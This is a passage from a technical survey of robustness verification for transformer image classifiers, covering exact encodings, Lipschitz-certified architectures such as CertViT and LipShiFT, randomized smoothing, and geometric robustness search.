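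Sparsemax has finitely many linear pieces, so it can be written exactly as constraints in an optimisation problem. Liao and colleagues base these constraints on the usual algorithm for computing sparsemax, which sorts the scores, counts those that receive a positive weight, and calculates the threshold τ from them. They use a matrix of binary variables to describe the sorting, more binary variables to mark the scores with positive weight, and a quadratic constraint to handle the division in τ. They also encode the network's ReLUs with binary variables, as exact verifiers for ReLU networks do.

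The products of queries and keys, and of attention weights and values, remain as quadratic constraints. The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Liao and colleagues use the commercial optimiser Gurobi to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Apart from numerical tolerances, the size of that perturbation is the network's true robustness at the given input, whereas a relaxation gives only a lower bound.

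Their application was lane departure warning. The network takes ten time steps of driving data, with 14 features each, and predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane, on which side and when. The verified transformer had one layer and two heads of size four, and only the last time step could change. Even so, the program had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

On five test inputs, Gurobi took an average of 2,367 seconds with a time limit of about an hour, and it did not finish all of them. Liao and colleagues shortened this in two ways. They bounded each attention weight by setting its own score to one end of its range and all other scores to the opposite end, which usually left a range about a tenth as wide as the full one from 0 to 1. They also searched for counterexamples in shells, first within a distance of 0.01, then between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. If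 time runs out, the shells already searched still give a certified radius. Together, these changes cut the average to 223 seconds.

Liao and colleagues used exact verification to compare transformers with feedforward networks. They trained five transformers and five networks of similar size in which a further feedforward block replaced attention, and tested each on 20 inputs at an ℓ1 radius of 0.01. The feedforward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. Because the verification was exact, this gap reflects the networks themselves, at least on this small task. With a relaxation, it could have come from looser bounds on attention. The gap was smaller in an earlier comparison of one network of each kind on 60 inputs, where the transformer was more robust on 26 and less robust on 32.

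The encoding grows too fast for a Vision Transformer. Sorting n scores takes n² binary variables, so ViT-Base, with 197 scores per row, 197 rows per head and 144 heads, would need about 1.1 billion for the sorting alone. The formula for a_j and the requirement that the weights add up to one already determine τ, so a solver could skip the sorting, treat τ as an unknown and use one binary variable per score. That would still leave 5.6 million binary variables and hundreds of millions of quadratic terms.

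### What the replacements cost in accuracy

Liao and colleagues also trained each transformer with softmax and with three forms of layer normalisation. The table gives the share of correctly predicted departure directions.

| Layer normalisation | Sparsemax, 1 layer | Softmax, 1 layer | Sparsemax, 2 layers | Softmax, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.01% | 98.01% | 98.50% | 98.55% |
| Without division | 98.31% | 97.95% | 98.52% | 98.61% |
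| None | 98.34% | 98.21% | 98.54% | 98.64% |

Sparsemax was never more than 0.1 percentage points behind softmax. For predicting the time of departure, where the differences were larger, it did better in four of the six comparisons. These results are weak evidence about image classifiers with 197 tokens and twelve layers, where ignoring most tokens could have a greater effect.

Layer normalisation without division subtracts the mean from each entry and then rescales it by a fixed, trained factor. This removes the square, the square root and the division, so the step is linear. Division loosens the bounds because its denominator can be close to zero. If the centred entry lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.4, interval arithmetic bounds the quotient between 0.25 and 3, which raises the ratio of the upper bound to the lower from 3 to 12.

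Dropping the division changed the accuracy of Liao and colleagues' transformers by between −0.06 and +0.30 percentage points. Shi and colleagues report comparable accuracy for their sentiment classifiers. Removing normalisation altogether gave the best accuracy of the three in every column of the table, but these networks have at most two layers, and deep transformers depend much more on normalisation to train stably.

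The Vision Transformer benchmark in the verification competition uses batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. During training, batch normalisation rescales each feature with the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses stored values, so the verifier can merge it with the next layer. This change removes the same three nonlinear operations as dropping the division, but still normalises features during training. Ladner and colleagues give no accuracy for the same networks with layer normalisation, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. The change isn't always necessary, since GenBaB verified most of the hard instances on small transformers that still contained squares, square roots and divisions.

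Replacing GELU with ReLU removes the only curved function in the MLP. The benefit can be large, since ReLU splits accounted for nearly all the additional proofs that GenBaB achieved on Vision Transformers. It is less clear how much the replacement reduces accuracy, because neither the GenBaB experiments nor those of Liu and colleagues include the same transformer with GELU. Even the TinyBERT in the BuFFeT experiments uses ReLU, although BERT itself uses GELU.

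### Whether a proof carries over

A proof about a modified network does not by itself prove anything about the original, even if both have identical trained weights. For example, the margin could be the attention-weighted sum of the values 1, 1 and −15, with the same scores as before (1, 0.5 and −1). Sparsemax gives the third token zero attention weight, so the margin is 1. Softmax gives it a weight of 0.08, so the margin is −0.24. In practice the trained weights also differ, because researchers train the modified network separately. Similar accuracy on test images doesn't make the proof apply to the original, since two networks can agree on every test image and still disagree at some point in the ball around one of them.

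A robustness proof for the modified transformer applies to the original only if the difference between their outputs is also bounded. If each logit differs by at most δ throughout the perturbation ball, each margin differs by at most 2δ, so proving that the modified network's margin stays above 2δ also proves the original robust. But finding δ requires sound bounds on the original's softmax, GELU and layer normalisation over the same ball, and the modification was meant to avoid computing those bounds.

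Such a bound is easy to find for a single activation. GELU never lies above ReLU and is at most 0.17 below it, so a verifier could replace each GELU with a ReLU minus an unknown error between 0 and 0.17. It could then split the ReLUs as usual, and the proof would hold for the GELU network. But the errors add up, because each output of the MLP in ViT-Base is a weighted sum of 3,072 activations. If the weights have an average size of 0.02, the total error could reach about 10. Linear bounds fitted to the GELU curve itself are much tighter when the activation's input range is narrow.

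If a transformer with ReLU and simpler normalisation is accurate enough, its developers can deploy it instead of the original, and the proof then covers the network in use. This is the strongest argument for modified networks. Verification can also draw on years of work on ReLU splitting, slope tuning and exact solvers. For a new safety-critical system, ease of verification can be a design requirement like speed or memory. So far, however, researchers have measured the loss of accuracy only on small networks and simple tasks.

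General methods have the advantage when the network is already trained. Retraining a large Vision Transformer with different operations takes a lot of compute and may reduce its accuracy, while a method such as GenBaB can in principle verify the original network. BuFFeT's proofs also hold for the original network, because it uses ReLUs only in the bounds. General methods are useful for modified networks too. Sparsemax, ReLU and simpler normalisation all leave the products of queries and keys in place, so a ReLU solver cannot verify such a transformer without additional bounds on these products. *LipShiFT* (2025) avoids the products by replacing self-attention with a shift operation that has no trained parameters.

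## Guarantees for full-size Vision Transformers: Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

LipShiFT belongs to a family of methods that certify images using a single limit on how fast the network's output can change. The limit applies to every image, so these methods do not need to propagate bounds for each one. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, without using the network's structure. Both approaches can run on models as large as ViT-Base, whereas the two networks in the competition's Vision Transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters. But the guarantees they give usually concern the ℓ2 norm and often apply to a different classifier from the one users started with.

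### A certified radius from the class margin

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Suppose F computes the logits and both distances are Euclidean. A perturbation δ then moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖. The margin between the top class and another class shrinks fastest when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the logits move by a total distance t, each of the two changes by t/√2, so the margin falls by √2·t. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

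‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L),

where M is the margin over the runner-up. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, point out that this certificate takes only one forward pass once L is known.

With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant L of 10, the radius is 0.141, or 36/255, the usual test radius for colour photographs in this literature. Certifying an image at that radius requires a margin of about a fifth of L. A large constant doesn't shrink the radius if the margins are proportionally large, since multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both the constant and the margins by ten.

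Computing the smallest valid L exactly is NP-hard, so most methods multiply the constants of the individual layers. The product is a valid bound but can be far too large. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Residual connections make this worse because they can raise a block's constant from L to 1 + L. ViT-Base has 24 such blocks, so even if each had a constant of 1 before adding the residual connection, the product would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The division in layer normalisation can also magnify a perturbation by a factor of 1,000 if a token's entries are nearly equal and the constant δ is 10⁻⁶.

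### Attention without a global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses a token at zero and shows that this token's output becomes more sensitive as the other tokens spread out.

Three tokens with one entry each are enough to see this. Let the tokens be x, c and −c, and let the first token's score for each token be their product. At x = 0 all three scores are 0, so the attention weights are equal. The slope of the first token's output with respect to x is then

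(2c² + 1)/3.

The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10, and 6,667 for c = 100. A small change in x shifts attention towards one of the outer tokens, and the further out they are, the more this moves the output.

Images have bounded pixel values, so a Vision Transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on them. Vuckovic, Baratin and des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, suggest controlling this constant by limiting how far apart the tokens can be. However, the known bounds for dot-product attention grow with the number of tokens and their size, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

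As an alternative, Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. Queries and keys share one weight matrix, so a token attends most to tokens similar to itself. In the example, with scores of −(x − x_j)², the slope at x = 0 is 1.42 for c = 1 and almost exactly 1 for c = 10, because the distant tokens now receive very little attention. The Lipschitz constant still depends on the number of tokens, which makes a tight bound difficult for images with many patches.

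### CertViT on ImageNet models

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) replaces the attention layers of pre-trained Vision Transformers with L2 attention and trains the new layers while the rest of the encoder is frozen. It then reduces the Lipschitz constant of each layer by alternating two steps. The first moves every weight slightly towards zero. The second adjusts the weights to keep the layer's outputs close to those of the pre-trained network. A final round of ordinary training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

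They tested 14 models pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The table shows five of them. The attack column gives accuracy on 1,000 images under a PGD attack, and the last column gives the margin needed for a certificate, computed from the formula above.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified | Lipschitz bound | Margin needed |
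|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, 16 × 16 patches | 5.2 | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.2 | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% | 13.6 | 2.7 |
| ViT-Small, 16 × 16 patches | 20.2 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% | 72.9 | 15 |
| ViT-Base, 16 × 16 patches | 79.2 | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 1,720 | 343 |
| ViT-Large, 16 × 16 patches | 278.4 | 77.8% | 74.8% | 0% | 1.7 billion | 340 million |

Only the two smallest models received any certificates. The other twelve, including all four Swin transformers, had a certified accuracy of zero. Within the ViT family, larger models withstood attacks better, so the zeros don't mean that the larger models are fragile. Gupta and Verma attribute the zeros to a very loose bound that grows with depth and the number of parameters. For ViT-Base, CertViT lowered the bound from about 10²⁹ to 1,720, which was still far too high for certification.

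The certificates for the tiny models also need a small correction. Gupta and Verma use 1.12 as GELU's Lipschitz constant, which they read off a graph, but GELU's maximum slope is 1.129, at the inflection point √2. Over twelve layers, rounding down could make the bound up to 10% too small, so a few of the images counted as certified may fall just short of certification.

### Removing attention

CertViT reduces the Lipschitz constant but doesn't train the network to have large margins. *LipShiFT* does both, using a loss function that includes the constant and rewards margins large enough for a certificate. Its shift operation passes part of each patch's features to neighbouring patches. The shift only rearranges numbers, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipShiFT also drops the division in normalisation and replaces GELU with an activation that sorts pairs of values, which also has a constant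 of 1.

The next table gives accuracy and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The CertViT figures are for smaller transformers that Gupta and Verma trained on each dataset. The last column shows a 2024 residual convolutional network by Hu and colleagues, which has 49 million parameters, as does LipShiFT. "Extra images" means the training set included additional images from a generative model.

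| Data | CertViT | LipShiFT | LipShiFT, extra images | Convolutional, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1% / 33.1% | 71.8% / 63.2% | 73.6% / 65.2% | 87.0% / 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% / 9.1% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 44.5% / 35.8% | 62.1% / 50.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.3% / 2.3% | 36.2% / 28.1% | – | 48.4% / 37.0% |

LipShiFT certifies far more images than CertViT at similar accuracy, but part of the gain may come from its larger size. On Tiny ImageNet, LipShiFT has 49 million parameters and CertViT has 9.1 million. The LipShiFT paper overstates CertViT's parameter count tenfold, and so claims that LipShiFT beats a model nearly twice its size.

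A more serious problem concerns dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. LipShiFT multiplies its Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate when it computes certificates. In PyTorch, the software used for the experiments, dropout does nothing at test time, so the smaller constant isn't justified for the network being certified. A higher dropout rate can then increase the number of certificates without making the network more robust. The paper links the high certified accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.6 to this scaling. Under a strong collection of attacks, the network still classified 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, just above the certified 63.2%. This result is consistent with the certified total but doesn't prove it.

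Transformers that keep some form of attention have done less well. In 2023, Qi and colleagues introduced LipsFormer, which bases attention on cosine similarity, and tested it on ImageNet. The LipShiFT paper notes that they reported neither a measured Lipschitz constant nor robust accuracy. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

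The largest Lipschitz-certified networks have no attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales to more than a billion parameters and outperforms earlier Lipschitz methods in both ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. It combines shifts between image positions with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each of these steps has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product bound stays at 1 however many are stacked. LipNeXt's design borrows from transformers, but its certificates don't apply to networks with attention.

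### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and does not require the network's Lipschitz constant. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every input value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier predicts most often.

Suppose the original classifier labels a share p of all possible noisy copies of an image "dog", with p above one half, and an attacker then moves the image by a distance r. The move changes how likely each noisy image is by a factor that depends only on that image's position along the direction of the move. The attacker therefore gains most if the "dog" region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, on the side away from the move.

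Along this direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable. For the region to have probability p, its boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The move brings the image closer to the boundary by r, which leaves a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This is above one half, so "dog" still wins, whenever

r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

As an example, let σ be 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and let 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the answer "dog". If p were exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. But the 10,000 copies are only a sample, and the true share could be lower. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence:

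0.9 − √( ln(1000) / 20,000 ) = 0.881.

The certified radius is therefore 0.5 × 1.18 = 0.59, about four times the radius in the Lipschitz experiments.

The derivation uses only the classifier's predictions, so it holds regardless of GELU, softmax, layer normalisation or the number of layers. Extra layers only increase the compute needed to pass each noisy copy of the input through the network. A network with no useful Lipschitz bound can still get a large certified radius if its predictions remain stable under noise.

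Classifiers often mislabel noisy images, because noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 127.5 grey levels. One remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images. Another, which Gupta and Verma credit to Salman and colleagues (2020), is to put a separate denoising network in front of a pre-trained classifier and smooth the combination, so the classifier needs no retraining.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) derives a related certificate from differential privacy, a theory of how much one change in the data can affect a randomised result. It compares average class scores instead of votes. Suppose that moving the image by at most some distance can multiply each average score by at most e^a and then add at most b. The top score may then fall to e^(−a)(s₁ − b), while the runner-up may rise to e^a·s₂ + b. The answer stays the same if

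s₁ > e^(2a)·s₂ + (1 + e^a)·b.

The method estimates both scores by sampling, using a lower confidence limit for s₁ and an upper one for s₂. It then searches for the largest distance at which the inequality still holds.

These sampling guarantees are statistical, so at 99.9% confidence per image, up to one certificate in 1,000 could be wrong on average. Using more copies reduces the uncertainty only slowly. In the example, an exact confidence limit gives a radius of 1.60 if all 10,000 copies agree and 1.91 if all 100,000 agree.

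The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. Without added noise, the original network may still misclassify a slightly altered image. To benefit from the guarantee, users must deploy the smoothed classifier's vote, which requires running the network many times for every image. Brau and colleagues name this computation and the probabilistic nature of the guarantee as the method's two main drawbacks.

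### Converting ℓ2 radii to grey levels

The verification competition lets every pixel value change by one grey level. In an image with d input values, such a change can have an ℓ2 length of √d grey levels. An ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius at most r/√d. The value of √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for the input of ViT-Base.

| ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ∞ radius covered, CIFAR-10 (grey levels) | Largest ℓ∞ radius covered, ViT-Base (grey levels) |
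|---|---|---|
| 36/255, Lipschitz experiments | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.59, smoothing with 9,000 of 10,000 votes | 2.7 | 0.39 |
| 1.60, smoothing with 10,000 of 10,000 votes | 7.4 | 1.05 |

The usual Lipschitz radius is too small, for either image size, to cover changing every value by one grey level. The certificates still cover some changes that an ℓ∞ radius of one grey level excludes, such as changing a single value by 36 grey levels. They also cover changing 1,296 values by one level each, which is less than 1% of the values in a 224 × 224 picture.

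At ViT-Base's input size, smoothing with σ = 0.5 can guarantee robustness to changes of up to one grey level in every pixel value only if the model gives the same answer on at least 99.88% of noisy copies. With σ = 1, 93.6% would be enough, but the noise's standard deviation would equal the whole range from black to white.

### Patches

Smoothing with noise protects poorly against a sticker, which can completely change a few hundred neighbouring pixels. Another form of smoothing handles stickers by hiding most of the image. The classifier sees one narrow vertical band at a time, and the final prediction is the class it assigns to the most bands.

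Suppose a 224 × 224 image has bands 19 pixels wide, one starting at each of the 224 columns and wrapping around at the edge. A sticker 32 pixels wide overlaps 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. At worst, it moves all 50 votes from the top class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. If the lead is more than 100 votes, no such sticker can change the answer, wherever it is and whatever it shows. There are only 224 bands, so the classifier can evaluate them all, and the guarantee is exact rather than statistical.

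Vision Transformers suit this scheme because attention accepts any number of tokens. A band of 19 pixels touches at most three of the fourteen columns of patches in ViT-Base, so the network can drop the other tokens and process at most 42 image tokens instead of 196. However, each vote relies on a thin strip of the picture, so if an object is recognisable only as a whole, its class may not win by enough votes.

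### Searching rotations and shifts

Rotating a photograph can change almost every pixel by a large amount, which puts the rotated image far outside any of the balls considered so far. But a single number, the angle, describes the rotation. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used this fact to test full-size models with a tool called GeoRobust.

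GeoRobust searches for the combination of rotation, scaling and two shifts that gives the smallest margin. It treats the network as a black box, divides the range of these four parameters into cells, and evaluates the margin at the centre of each. It then cuts the most promising cells into thirds and repeats. If the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, the search eventually comes arbitrarily close to the worst case. The number of rounds needed for a given precision can grow with the fourth power of that constant, because there are four parameters, so perturbing thousands of pixels independently would raise the exponent to the thousands.

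The tests on ImageNet models allowed rotations up to 20 degrees, scaling up to 10%, and shifts up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. The table includes BEiT and Swin, two variants of the Vision Transformer.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | After worst change found | Reported as verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 16 × 16 patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large ViT, 16 × 16 patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
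| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |

The drops in accuracy in the fourth column are certain, because each comes from an actual transformed image that the model misclassified. The last column is not a proof in the sense used for bound propagation. GeoRobust computes its lower bound from the steepest slope measured between evaluated points, and the margin may fall more steeply between them. It also computes the bound only around the best point so far, so it can miss a worse point in another box.

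Where Wang, Xu and colleagues could check GeoRobust's estimates, on single transformations of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, its verified shares exactly matched those from a fine grid search. GeoRobust took an average of 4.5 seconds per ImageNet picture for four parameters on a ResNet50, while TSS, a smoothing method for geometric changes, took about 1,200 seconds for a single parameter on the same architecture.

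A strict version of the search would need a proven Lipschitz constant, and the proven bounds for transformers are enormous. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead compute sound piecewise linear limits on the pixel values that a transformation can produce. Their method resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier methods, but the tests used only the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

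### More hardware for bound propagation

Bound propagation has also moved towards networks of ordinary size, though memory is often the limit because standard programs keep all weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques used to train large models to split these matrices across several GPUs. This would help with the very large forward bounds of ViT-Base.

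*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, a system that speeds up eight existing methods, including interval bounds and zonotopes. Its 44 test networks are fully connected, convolutional or residual, and the largest is VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. VGG-16 has more neurons than ViT-Base has GELU evaluations, but it has no attention. Faster programs and more memory make it possible to compute a bound on a network this large, but they don't tighten the relaxations.
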